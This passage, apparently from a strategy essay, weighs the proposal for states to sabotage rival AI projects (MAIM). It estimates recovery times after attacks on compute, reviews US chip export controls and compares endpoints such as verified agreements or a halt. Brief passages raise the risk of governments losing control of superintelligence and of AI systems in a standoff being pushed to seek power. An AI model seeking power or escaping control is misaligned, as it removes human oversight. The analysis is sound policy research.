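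Molad, an Israeli research institute critical of the policy, argues that Israel came to rely on deterrence instead of political arrangements as it became less interested in reaching any. Molad says governments then gave the army the "impossible mission" of making hostile neighbours accept the status quo.

Critics also say that force without a political aim loses support. The policy toward Iraq did lose allies, even while it was still containing Saddam. The evidence from Gaza is less clear. The Israeli public tolerated repeated rounds of fighting for more than a decade, largely because few Israelis died in them, and support for the strategy collapsed only after the October 2023 attack.

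Another objection is that a state that rules out removing its adversary and offers it no settlement leaves the adversary free to decide when the next crisis comes. Inbar's own account of Hamas provides some evidence for this. He wrote in JISS that Hamas knew Israel did not intend to overthrow it, and so raised the level of violence when it ran short of money, hoping that Israel and other governments would pay for calm. In 2023 Hamas launched a far deadlier attack on Israel.

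Repeated disruption without an endpoint is easiest to defend when the worst likely failure is tolerable and the adversary isn't gaining strength between rounds. Booters, which sell denial-of-service attacks, meet both conditions. Iraq was not gaining strength, but American leaders stopped believing that a failure would be tolerable. Hamas met neither condition by 2023, although Israeli officials thought it met both. A government that cannot name an endpoint can still decide in advance what evidence would make it abandon the strategy and what it would do instead. Neither the United States in the 1990s nor Israel before 2023 seems to have done this, and both chose their alternative after an attack.

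## The threat to sabotage a rival's AI projects

The proposal to sabotage rival AI projects rests almost entirely on reasoning about incentives, whereas Gaza, Iraq and the booters left records that researchers can study. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) set it out in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return.

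### The argument

Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If only one state had it, that state could develop new weapons much faster than anyone else, and might even find a way to neutralise its rivals' nuclear forces. It could promise not to use this power, but as with any rising state, nothing would hold it to the promise. The state might also lose control of the system. Hendrycks and Khoja point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that even the developer's allies would have reason to fear this loss of control.

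The argument also depends on AI projects being easier to damage than to defend. They need enormous amounts of expensive hardware concentrated in a few places, and most companies' security is lax. Hendrycks and his co-authors therefore expect capable states to sabotage any rival that makes a bid for dominance. Since every leading state can foresee this, each has a reason not to make such a bid.

The responses form an escalation ladder, from spying and deniable interference to military force. A state is supposed to escalate only as far as it must, and to keep talking to its rival as it does so. Under the proposal, states should also keep the standoff stable by not heavily fortifying their projects, building data centres away from towns and developing ways to check on each other. Hendrycks and Khoja want the standoff to last for some years, until states can replace it with an arrangement they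 can verify.

Critics dispute the premise that superintelligence would bring dominance. Wildeford and Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that China was only about six months behind the United States in 2025 and could probably steal an American model. Nuclear forces might also survive anything a superintelligence could devise. But a small lead could grow quickly if AI systems took over AI research, and a government that feared domination might attack even if its fear was mistaken.

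### A threat that works and a threat that fails

The threat to sabotage a rival's AI projects leads to repeated limited disruption only if it fails to deter states from trying to build superintelligence alone. When it fails, a state tries anyway, a rival damages its project, the developer rebuilds, and the rival has to decide whether to strike again. If no state tries, there is no sabotage, but this deterrence lasts only while the threatening side stays ready to act, as in the deterrence equilibrium in Gibilisco's game.

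Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. That case is a better example of a threat failing, because Iran kept enriching uranium despite the threats, and two wars followed.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argue that the threat might fail because a state loses its project whether it abandons it or a rival destroys it, so it may as well try. Suppose, with invented numbers, that superintelligence is worth 100 to a state and an attempt uses resources worth 20. Trying is worthwhile if the attempt has more than a 20 per cent chance of surviving sabotage, so the rival must be able to stop at least 80 per cent of attempts. If a failed attempt also brought a penalty of 30, such as sanctions, stopping 62 per cent would be enough. MAIM is mainly deterrence by denial, so sabotage must be very reliable unless the rival adds some punishment.

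Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race. Gradually escalating sabotage would push the state away from the riskiest methods and make it spend money on protection. If it still refused to negotiate, others would know its intentions and could "justifiably consider sober next steps". Hendrycks and Khoja are thus defending a campaign of disruption that might end in war, but they do not say how many rounds of sabotage should come before those steps.

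Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, assigns probabilities to the argument, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that Chinese attacks will delay American AI by at least six months and, if they do, a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that all three happen.

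The same figures imply a 42 per cent chance of serious sabotage and a 17 per cent chance that the United States carries on regardless, which could lead to repeated attacks or a wider war. But the multiplication leaves out the best outcome for MAIM, in which the threat is so convincing that China never has to attack. Delaney's second condition would then count as false, though he recognises that the United States might choose not to race if it expected to be attacked.

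### Seeing a rival's progress

A state can stop a rival's bid for superintelligence only if it notices the bid. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) describes how a state might mistake harmless activity for a bid and attack needlessly, or miss a real bid and fall permanently behind. Spies can count chips and data centres, but better algorithms are harder to see. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that needed much less infrastructure than leading American ones, and senior American officials said it surprised them.

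False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose a rival has a 5 per cent chance of making a bid each year, and a warning system detects 80 per cent of bids but also raises an alarm in 10 per cent of the years without one. Real alarms then come in 4 per cent of years and false ones in 9.5 per cent, so about 70 per cent of alarms are false. A state could demand stronger evidence before it acts, but it would then miss more than the one bid in five that the system already misses.

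Spying can itself make the rivalry worse. An agent inside a rival's laboratory can monitor its progress or steal its methods, and the rival can't tell which he was sent to do. Arnold expects both sides to respond with secrecy and disinformation. Each may then think it must strike first because the other is about to.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility is dangerous but say this is true of any race to superintelligence. They think MAIM would help, because states would rather allow some inspection than face an unrestrained race. Iran, however, kept inspectors out of the damaged sites after the 2025 strikes. Inspections would work under MAIM only if a government believed that openness made an attack less likely.

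### Where the red line would be

Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research and development entirely by themselves. They distinguish this from today's research, in which AI assists people.

The shift to AI that improves itself may be gradual. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, write that AI coding agents already play a crucial part in AI engineering, and that this is arguably an early stage of AI improving itself. Delaney fears that a state could advance in steps so small that none seemed worth a war.

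Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threat can deter without a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, and rivals seem unwilling to test the threshold. Mild sabotage could also show a rival that it had gone too far. But Hendrycks and Khoja agree that "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks, is too vague to serve as a threshold.

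Their example involves an attack, which is easy to recognise once it has happened. AI research, by contrast, is ordinary business for the companies that do it, and its small steps accumulate. Israel could ignore a few mortar rounds from Gaza without bringing a larger war closer, but a state that ignores each small increase in automation may eventually let the whole recursion happen.

David Abecassis, another critic, argues that a recursion might take only days or weeks, which would leave no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections range from months to years, and that states could agree on an earlier line if necessary. This would leave more time to act, but it would also prohibit more ordinary research and so create more occasions for sabotage.

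### Whether sabotage would work

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that sabotage would be nearly as reliable as a nuclear strike. A developer could rebuild a damaged data centre or continue elsewhere, and might eventually spread the work among many sites or move it somewhere better protected. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these defences would take a long time and make the developer less competitive. Both could be right if sabotage works at first but becomes less effective each time the developer adapts, much as the booters adapted to police seizures.

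Iran targeted commercial data centres in the Gulf in March 2026, and the damage caused regional outages, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026). Iran later threatened another data centre but did not carry out the threat. The March attacks came during a war and hit countries without nuclear weapons. They interrupted services, which is much easier than stopping a research programme.

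MAIM also requires states to deliberately leave their most valuable projects exposed. Delaney notes that if cyberattacks remain effective, a saboteur needs missiles less, so supporters of MAIM might not want the strongest possible cybersecurity. But weak security would also help thieves, including criminals with no interest in a stable balance of power. If states protect their projects, mild sabotage may stop working and leave only the more violent options.

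### Whether anyone would believe the threat

The threat works only if the target believes that its rival would risk war with a nuclear power to stop something most governments regard as normal. Delaney points out that China has issued many "final warnings" without acting on them, so American officials might mistake a real threat for a bluff.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as governments understand the danger. They compare this to mutual assured destruction, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. They add that intelligence agencies and cyber commands already spy on rivals and prepare to disrupt their technology, so a government could build on existing work. A state could also begin with mild interference to show that it was serious.

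Such a threat shows little sign of holding back American policy. Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), an opinion piece critical of the president, collects official statements about winning the AI race. They include a November 2025 executive order that compares the task to the Manhattan Project. In September 2026 Donald Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins".

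Some American analysts have considered sabotage by the United States. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* describes a report by Jacob Stokes, a national security official under President Obama, on what to do if China reaches AGI first. He suggests sabotage and cyberattacks, which might not provoke large-scale retaliation, and calls military force the final and most dangerous option. His proposal is not government policy, but Chinese planners may take note of it.

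### Retaliation

States could be deterred from carrying out the sabotage that MAIM threatens. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja cite much the same warning as evidence that vague threats can deter, but China would also have to consider it before sabotaging an American AI project. If the warning works as well as they think, it is evidence against MAIM, because it could deter the sabotage that MAIM relies on.

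Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, because a state sabotages a project when it sees a danger, without waiting to be attacked. They say it doesn't depend on attribution either, since fear of sabotage can deter a developer even if nobody would know who had done it. This answers the complaint that the saboteur may be unable to hit back, though not the worry that the developer will retaliate. An anonymous saboteur might avoid retaliation, but then mild sabotage could not show the developer which rival objected or what it wanted.

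They also argue that a bid for total dominance can count as an act of war, which would make sabotage a proportionate form of self-defence. Even if they are right, the argument would reduce the risk of retaliation only if the developer accepted it, and a government that thought its AI project was defensive would not accept it.

Deterrence could also protect AI projects. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Baum and colleagues suggested in 2022 that rival AI powers might coexist fairly peacefully if each credibly threatened to retaliate for attacks on its essential AI infrastructure. Wildeford and Delaney sketch a similar policy in which the United States would also protect and conceal its projects. They call this policy risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines.

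### How AI differs from the earlier cases

The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, unlike Hamas, Iraq, Syria and Iran when their opponents struck them. Any campaign between the two would therefore start at the point where another strike is too dangerous, which North Korea reached only after years of effort.

Repeated disruption also gives both sides practice. Kluth argues in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* that nuclear deterrence became stable because the superpowers faced the same choice repeatedly, and that the AI race is more like chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other. If the decisive step comes only once, a state can't learn from missing it. A saboteur with a 90 per cent chance of stopping each attempt would still have a 41 per cent chance of missing at least one of five attempts.

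*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) offers a formal account of why waiting is safer in a nuclear standoff. Let π be the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy, D the damage if it doesn't, and I the initial cost. A first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is greater than

(I + (1 − π)D)/π.

If I is 1, D is 100 and π is 10 per cent (all invented values), the prize must exceed 910. A state that waits survives, so both sides wait. Under the model's assumptions about the AI race, the first state to build AGI that it can control will dominate the other completely, and both states are ruined if the leader fails to control its system. Waiting is therefore dangerous, and each side has a reason to move first.

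MAIM is meant to make waiting safer by giving the state that is behind a way to stop the leader. How much safer depends on how well sabotage works. The model also assumes complete dominance, an assumption that critics of MAIM dispute.

The saboteur may also be building superintelligence. To make a rival stop, a state has to threaten it with sabotage if it continues and promise to leave it safe if it stops. That promise means little from a state that is still racing. Delaney thinks that if China attacked American projects while expanding its own, the United States would probably escalate. He adds that a China frightened enough to attack might also agree to limit its own development. Russia has less chance of winning the race, so it may have a stronger motive for sabotage, but it also has less AI development to give up in return.

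### Giving rivals less reason to strike

A leading state could instead try to reassure its rivals. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival, even if it could. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that such assurances could work and say that Russia would take no comfort from them.

Patell and Guest agree that the hardest version of the problem may have no simple solution. Spending money now would not prove much about a government's intentions, because one that planned to dominate its rivals would also spend it to gain time to prepare. A penalty for later breaking a promise not to dominate could work, but in their model it must be at least as large as the gain from domination. A promise might also fail to bind the next president, or the same president once he had far more power.

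Patell and Guest's near-term suggestions include regular diplomacy, a larger role for Congress in decisions to attack first, and instructions for American AI systems to respect other countries' sovereignty. More speculatively, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in another jurisdiction and use them remotely. That jurisdiction could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its word. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that Washington would accept such measures today.

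Restraint looks more promising if the rival is uncertain. In the model, if being dominated would be ten times as bad for the rival as starting a preventive war, it should attack only if it thinks domination is more than 10 per cent likely. Suppose it sees a 50 per cent chance that AI can provide an advantage large enough for domination, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would then get it, and a 50 per cent chance that the United States would use it to dominate. The combined chance is 12.5 per cent, so the rival attacks. If American restraint lowered the last probability to 35 per cent, the combined chance would fall to 8.75 per cent and the rival would wait. Partial reassurance can therefore be enough, although nobody could measure these probabilities so exactly.

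Reassurance about American intentions would not help a rival that feared an accident, because the United States' promise to respect other countries would not restrain a superintelligence it had lost control of. Rendall and colleagues count loss of control among the three main dangers of an AI race, along with war and being overtaken. They think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and recommend that the United States work on AI safety, both alone and with others, and avoid provoking China into a race.

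## How long disruption would delay AI development

Sabotaging a rival's AI project would be very dangerous, so the length of the delay it could cause matters. Rocket makers in Gaza could recover from a strike only by making more rockets, whereas AI developers can both replace lost hardware and find methods that need less of it.

Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a new training method halves the computation needed for a given level of performance, the same chips provide twice as much effective compute. An attack can destroy the chips, but the method survives as long as somebody remembers it or has a copy.

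### The regrowth formula applied to AI

According to *AI chips*, by the research institute Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Suppose a country's hardware grows at this rate and an attack destroys 90 per cent of it. The regrowth formula then gives a recovery time of ln 10 / ln 2.5, or about 2.5 years. If algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows by a factor of 7.5 a year and recovers in about 1.1 years. If they become six times as efficient each year, it recovers in about 0.85 years.

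These figures are illustrative. They assume that the attack does not change the rate of growth, so a country left with a tenth of its chips also receives a tenth of the new chips it would otherwise have received. But factories may go on delivering new chips at the same pace after an attack on the installed ones. A country whose stock grows 2.5 times a year adds one and a half times its existing stock over the next 12 months, so if deliveries continued as before, it could replace a 90 per cent loss in about 0.70 years. The table compares the two cases.

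| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Recovery from a 90% loss if deliveries fall in proportion | Recovery from a 90% loss if deliveries continue as planned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 years | 0.70 years |
| 2 times | 1.4 years | 0.51 years |
| 3 times | 1.1 years | 0.45 years |
| 6 times | 0.85 years | 0.38 years |
| 10 times | 0.72 years | 0.34 years |

If deliveries fall in proportion and growth stays steady, the developer remains behind its original schedule by the time shown. If deliveries continue as planned, the delay shrinks, and two years after the attack the developer's hardware would be only about two months behind schedule.

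### How reliable the growth rates are

The hardware estimate has changed within a year. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that global AI computing capacity was doubling every seven months, or growing by a factor of about 3.3 a year. The October estimate is a factor of 2.5 a year, or doubling every nine months. It measures quarterly additions, which Epoch AI says grew about sixfold in 2023. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips.

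The rate also depends on what the chips are used for. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown by a factor of 2.6 in a year, while capacity for running AI agents had grown by a factor of 4.6, because running agents also depends on memory and on the connections between chips. At the higher rate, recovering from a 90 per cent loss takes 1.5 years, even without better algorithms. Epoch AI also reports that the computing power used to train the leading language models has grown faster still, by a factor of roughly five a year since 2020.

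Estimates of algorithmic progress vary much more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found efficiency improving by a factor of roughly two to six each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for models that matched earlier ones with less computing power in training. The computing power needed fell by a factor of 2 to 400 a year, with a median of around 10, though the paper calls this method quite unreliable because there are few models to compare.

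Algorithms are even less certain to keep improving at the usual pace after a developer loses most of its hardware. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that two changes could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023. Developers replaced an older network design, the LSTM, with the transformer, and later found a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both changes improve efficiency more at larger scales, so a developer reduced to a tenth of its chips would lose some of the benefit of methods it already knew.

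In the extreme case, where efficiency depends only on scale, effective compute recovers only when the hardware is restored. If deliveries had fallen in proportion to the loss, recovery would take 2.5 years, regardless of how fast algorithms had seemed to improve before the disruption.

### A simulation of attacks on computing capacity

A simulation of attacks on American and Chinese computing capacity estimates a delay of roughly one to five years. It assumes that a country reaches a milestone such as superintelligence once it can train a model with a certain amount of effective compute. It forecasts how much computing power each country will have and how quickly that power will produce better algorithms. It then removes some of the hardware, reruns the forecast and compares the dates. China starts with about 14 per cent of the world's computing power, but its share falls to 9 per cent by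 the time of the attack because the simulation's author expects the United States to close some of China's import routes.

In the simulation, a country that loses 50 to 90 per cent of its installed capacity once is delayed very little, because each year brings more new computing power than the last. The longest delay from losing the supply of new chips is nearly ten times as long. Losing both adds little to the longest delay, but the delay stays long even when the attack comes later. Delays are longest in the persistent scenario, where the country also loses 90 per cent of its new capacity every month, so hardly any new hardware survives long enough to be useful.

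In every simulated scenario, an attack in the last year before superintelligence caused a delay of at most three years. The simulation assumes that AI systems would be doing much of the research by then, so algorithms would be improving very quickly.

The developers recover by installing new chips and improving their algorithms, as in the formula. A government can also help them recover by concentrating what survives in a single project. In the simulation, the government gives 90 per cent of the country's remaining computing power to the leading company, which stops serving customers and uses all of it for research.

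Suppose the leading company has 20 per cent of the country's computing power and spends 37 per cent of its share on customers, as the simulation assumes. That leaves 12.6 per cent of the country's total for its research project. If an attack destroys 90 per cent of the total and the company receives nine-tenths of the rest, the project has 9 per cent of the original total, a loss of less than a third. If the attack destroyed only half the total, the project would have 45 per cent, more than three times as much as before, so a weak attack could speed up the project it was meant to delay.

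### Why early action delays most

An interruption in the supply of chips causes more delay when it comes well before a milestone, because most of a fast-growing industry's hardware is new. When the stock of chips grows 2.5-fold each year, 60 per cent of the chips in use arrived during the previous year, and 84 per cent during the previous two. If deliveries stopped two years before a milestone, the developer would have only 16 per cent of the hardware it had planned to have by then, compared with 93 per cent if they stopped a month before.

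Destroying 90 per cent of the chips installed two years before a milestone would remove only 14 per cent of the stock planned for when the milestone arrives, so an early attack would be mostly wasted. An attack near the end would leave the developer the least time to replace its chips. But the developer would also have the strongest reasons to concentrate its surviving chips then, and its algorithms might be improving faster than ever.

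A government would have little evidence to justify acting early. Years before superintelligence, it would have little more than forecasts and perhaps reports from spies. Clear evidence, such as AI systems that do most AI research, would arrive when most of the necessary hardware was already running. The simulation's author doubts that governments would take such an extreme step early enough to cause the longest delay. Waiting for better evidence shortens the possible delay, but nobody knows how quickly, because nobody knows when superintelligence would arrive without disruption.

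### The simulation's weakest assumptions

The simulation assumes that the country keeps building at its planned pace while under attack. Its author acknowledges that investors and insurers would hesitate to pay for data centres that might be destroyed, and leaves open whether the government would pay instead. According to Epoch AI, five companies held about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so decisions by a few boards could change the result.

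Suppose, with invented figures, that a milestone requires 100 times today's effective compute, that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, and that hardware grows by a factor of 2.5 each year. The milestone is then 2.3 years away. Losing 90 per cent of the hardware would delay it by 1.1 years, to 3.4 years away, if both growth rates stayed the same. If frightened investors also cut hardware growth to a factor of 1.5 each year, the delay would double to 2.3 years, and the milestone would be 4.6 years away. The slower growth would cause a longer delay for a more distant milestone.

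A government that believed its survival depended on superintelligence might instead spend more, as Saddam Hussein did after the Osirak raid. But it would still need chips, and money cannot quickly replace a missing supplier. A severe disruption of the chip trade would also hurt some countries much more than others. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports an estimate that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States.

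The simulation's treatment of algorithms could make its estimated delays too short or too long. It ties algorithmic improvement to the growth of computing power, which is more realistic than assuming a fixed rate. But it also assumes that each improvement helps equally at every scale, which *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* disputes. If the largest gains need large amounts of computing power, the true delays would be longer. They would also be longer if AI systems speed up research less than the simulation assumes, because the three-year limit depends on that acceleration. The delays could be shorter if having few chips leads a developer to study efficiency more intensively than it previously had reason to.

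The government may also be unable to concentrate the surviving chips so thoroughly, because they would belong to many companies and sit in many places. That would make them harder to combine for a single large training run, though they would still be useful for separate experiments.

### The shrinking interval between interventions

A state that wanted to hold its rival back permanently would have to intervene repeatedly. Suppose it removed 90 per cent of its rival's effective compute each time that compute returned to today's level. If effective compute grew by a factor of 7.5 a year, the state would have to intervene every 1.1 years. If it grew by a factor of 15, the state would have to intervene every ten months.

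The intervals would become much shorter if AI took over AI research. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives a median guess that effective compute would grow about a millionfold in the first year after a company fully automated its research, if the company went as fast as possible. At that pace, making up a tenfold loss would take two months. The guess is speculative, and losing hardware would also slow the automated research. If growth were a thousandfold a year instead, making up the loss would still take only four months.

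Short intervals leave less time to negotiate or to check what the last intervention achieved, and they make the risk accumulate faster. At the invented 3 per cent risk per cycle used earlier, disaster becomes more likely than not within 25 cycles. That would take about 29 years if each cycle lasted 1.1 years, but little more than four years if each lasted two months.

### Whether AI development could be stopped permanently

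*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that deterrence could slow AI progress but is unlikely to halt it permanently. Improvements in algorithms and chips do not depend on large amounts of hardware in particular places, so sabotage would not stop them. Researchers are also learning to train models on computers spread over many locations. With enough of these gains, developers could go beyond today's most advanced systems without large data centres.

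If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a model that needs 243,000 chips today would need only 1,000 in five years. A state trying to prevent anyone from building such a model would have to watch and disrupt smaller and smaller projects, which a growing number of people could run.

In discussing how states could monitor an agreement, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also note that the most advanced AI may continue to need large computing clusters, which are relatively easy to find. Both claims can be true, because the most advanced systems keep getting larger while any fixed level of capability gets cheaper. Disruption might therefore work for longer at keeping a rival from taking the lead than at keeping everyone from gaining a particular dangerous capability.

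This argument depends on the premise that algorithms would keep improving without large amounts of hardware. Suppose persistent attacks held a country's hardware at a tenth of its present level. If algorithms still became three times as efficient each year, the country would return to its present effective compute in 2.1 years. If they became only 1.2 times as efficient each year because researchers lacked chips for experiments, it would take almost 13 years. Although temporary, a delay that long might outlast the governments involved and the rivalry between them.

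The value of a delay also depends on how people use it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it could give researchers time to develop better ways to control AI systems, and give societies time to prepare. But they warn that countries in a standoff might build AI systems to prevail over their adversaries, which could encourage the systems to seek power. They cannot say whether deterrence would make loss of control more or less likely overall. The simulation's author is more pessimistic about delays imposed by force, and expects the country under attack to move its research into protected sites under military control and to put the ability to defeat its attacker ahead of safety.

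### American export controls on chips

The United States has tried to slow China's AI development without violence by restricting the chips China can buy. Like a campaign of repeated strikes, the controls have come in rounds, and each round has led to workarounds that the next was meant to block.

In October 2022 the United States barred sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and much of the equipment for making advanced chips. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, then sold slower versions that complied with the rules. The Chinese company DeepSeek used one of these, the H800, to train the base model for R1. New rules in October 2023 covered those versions too, and Nvidia designed the even weaker H20. In December 2024 the United States restricted advanced memory chips and more manufacturing equipment, and in April 2025 it required licences for the H20.

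Washington then partly reversed the policy. It agreed to license the H20 again in the summer of 2025, and in December President Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Nvidia was preparing to export the H200. The pause in H20 sales had helped Huawei overtake Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power, at least by the chips' rated speed, which may not match their real performance.

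Chinese companies have also obtained chips through smugglers. Epoch AI's central estimate of the number of chips and servers physically moved into China is higher than those of two other research groups, but within their margins of uncertainty. It excludes computing power that Chinese customers rent from data centres abroad. American rules generally allow such rentals, subject to checks on the customer and the use.

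Despite these workarounds, China has far less hardware than the United States. Epoch AI's import data suggest that since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that a large Huawei data centre had 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest. Epoch AI reports that the capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so the Huawei site is a little over two years behind.

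The gap between the two countries' AI models is much smaller. In 2025 Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, which cites usage data from April 2026, says the gap has narrowed from an estimated 12 to 14 months to two or three, even though the United States tightened its controls for much of that time. It concludes that denying China computing power may not preserve an American lead.

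The regrowth formula predicts a longer lag. If effective compute grows 7.5 times a year, a country with about a seventh of its rival's hardware should be roughly a year behind. The comparison is crude, because hardware figures show where chips are rather than who uses them, and companies use many chips to serve customers. Estimates of the gap between models also depend on which tests or measures of popularity researchers choose. But these errors would have to be large to explain the difference between a predicted lag of a year and an estimated lag of two or three months.

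Supporters of the controls can answer that China might have caught up or taken the lead without them. The Institute for Progress's *Emerging Technology* argues that restrictions on manufacturing equipment prevent Huawei and other Chinese companies from making AI chips at scale. Critics say that selling American chips to China would slow the growth of Huawei's business, but the institute replies that the Chinese government would create demand for domestic chips anyway. If the institute is right, the controls on equipment have lengthened China's regrowth interval more than the controls on finished chips, which Nvidia and smugglers repeatedly got around. Hardware may also matter more later, when companies need many chips to run AI systems that do research as well as to train models.

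The Chinese case probably understates how long sabotage would delay a leading developer. Chinese companies have been catching up with American developers that kept working, so they could read American research, study American products and see which approaches worked. A leader stopped by an attack would have nobody ahead of it to learn from and would have to make the next advances with whatever hardware it had left.

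## What a settled endpoint for AI would be

Sabotage and export controls can postpone dangerous AI, but someone has to keep postponing it until another change removes the danger. *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, helps to identify that change by distinguishing state risks from step risks. A state risk grows with the time spent in a condition, as the risk of an asteroid impact grows with each year that humanity has no defence against one. A step risk comes with a single transition and ends when it is over. Bostrom compares it to crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast doesn't halve the danger. He treats the creation of superintelligence mainly as a step risk.

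### Postponing a step

Repeated intervention delays the building of superintelligence, but the delay has risks of its own. Suppose, with invented figures, that building superintelligence now carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, and that each year of waiting carries a 1 per cent risk from other causes, such as a war over AI. Ten years of delay that change nothing else raise the total risk to about 28 per cent. The delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk from building superintelligence to below about 11.5 per cent. If the interventions are themselves dangerous and raise the risk of waiting to 3 per cent a year, ten years of waiting carry a 26 per cent risk, which is worse than building superintelligence now, even if building it later would be perfectly safe.

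Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, puts the same distinction into an equation for the monthly risk of catastrophe:

λ = (h + kv)·e^(−S)

Here h is the danger of having AI of a given capability in use, v is the speed at which capability rises, k is the danger of each unit of new capability, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. A pause sets v to zero, which removes the step risk, but the state risk h remains and falls only as S grows. At the paper's baseline rate, a year of safety research cuts the risk at any given capability to 36 per cent of what it was. Sabotage also sets v to zero but adds nothing to S, and it might slow the growth of S by destroying computers that safety researchers use.

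Toby Ord, another philosopher, defines the endpoint in *The Precipice* (2020) as existential security, a condition in which the risk of humanity permanently losing its future is low and stays low. A small constant risk per year would not qualify, because it accumulates. Existential security is a broader goal than an endpoint for AI, since it also covers pandemics and nuclear war. But it is less strict in that it allows inspections to continue forever if they are reliable enough, whereas a settled endpoint would make them unnecessary.

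### Five candidates

| Endpoint | Interventions could stop when | What would have to continue |
|---|---|---|
| A verified agreement | Every capable state would rather comply than race | Inspections, and readiness to respond to cheating |
| AI shown to be safe | Developers can show that a superintelligence would act as people intend | Protection against anyone who builds an unsafe one |
| Strong defences | Society can withstand attacks that use dangerous AI | Improving the defences as attacks improve |
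| Control by one actor | No rival can build comparable AI | Preventing new rivals, and restraining the actor itself |
| Permanent restriction | Nobody is able to build superintelligence | Control over chips, and probably over research |

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. It would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research, but let people keep using today's safe applications. These restrictions would last only until development could continue without catastrophic risk. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, thinks states could feasibly verify some agreements, but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in weapons and other mobile devices.

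Safe AI is also the ultimate goal in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025). Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation that also produced the draft agreement. They want governments to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere, and then use it to halt development until researchers have "justified confidence" that it can safely resume. The halt might last decades.

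Barnett and Scher compare four regimes by the dangers each would bring. They rate the halt low for loss of control, misuse and war, and middling for the world becoming locked into bad conditions. They rate a race by the United States to control AI alone high on everything except misuse. Leaving development to lightly regulated companies rates high for loss of control and misuse, and a regime of mutual sabotage like MAIM rates high for war and middling for loss of control. They also ask how states might move from sabotage to an agreement. The ratings are their own judgements, and both researchers favour a halt, though they concede that it is hard to implement and isn't a complete strategy.

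Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, argued in 2023 for what he calls defensive acceleration. He proposes investing heavily in technologies that protect people, so that dangerous AI becomes tolerable even if hostile actors have it. This might work for computer security, since the same AI that finds a flaw can help to fix it. Barnett and Scher are pessimistic because biological weapons appear much easier to make than to defend against.

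Control by one actor would end the race because no competitors would remain. Barnett and Scher base their version on scenarios by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The winning project would have to keep its lead, turn it into a decisive advantage, keep control of its own AI, and prevent anyone from using the project to seize power. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends that such a project plan its end state from the beginning, set risk thresholds at which work must halt, and require positive evidence of safety before each new stage.

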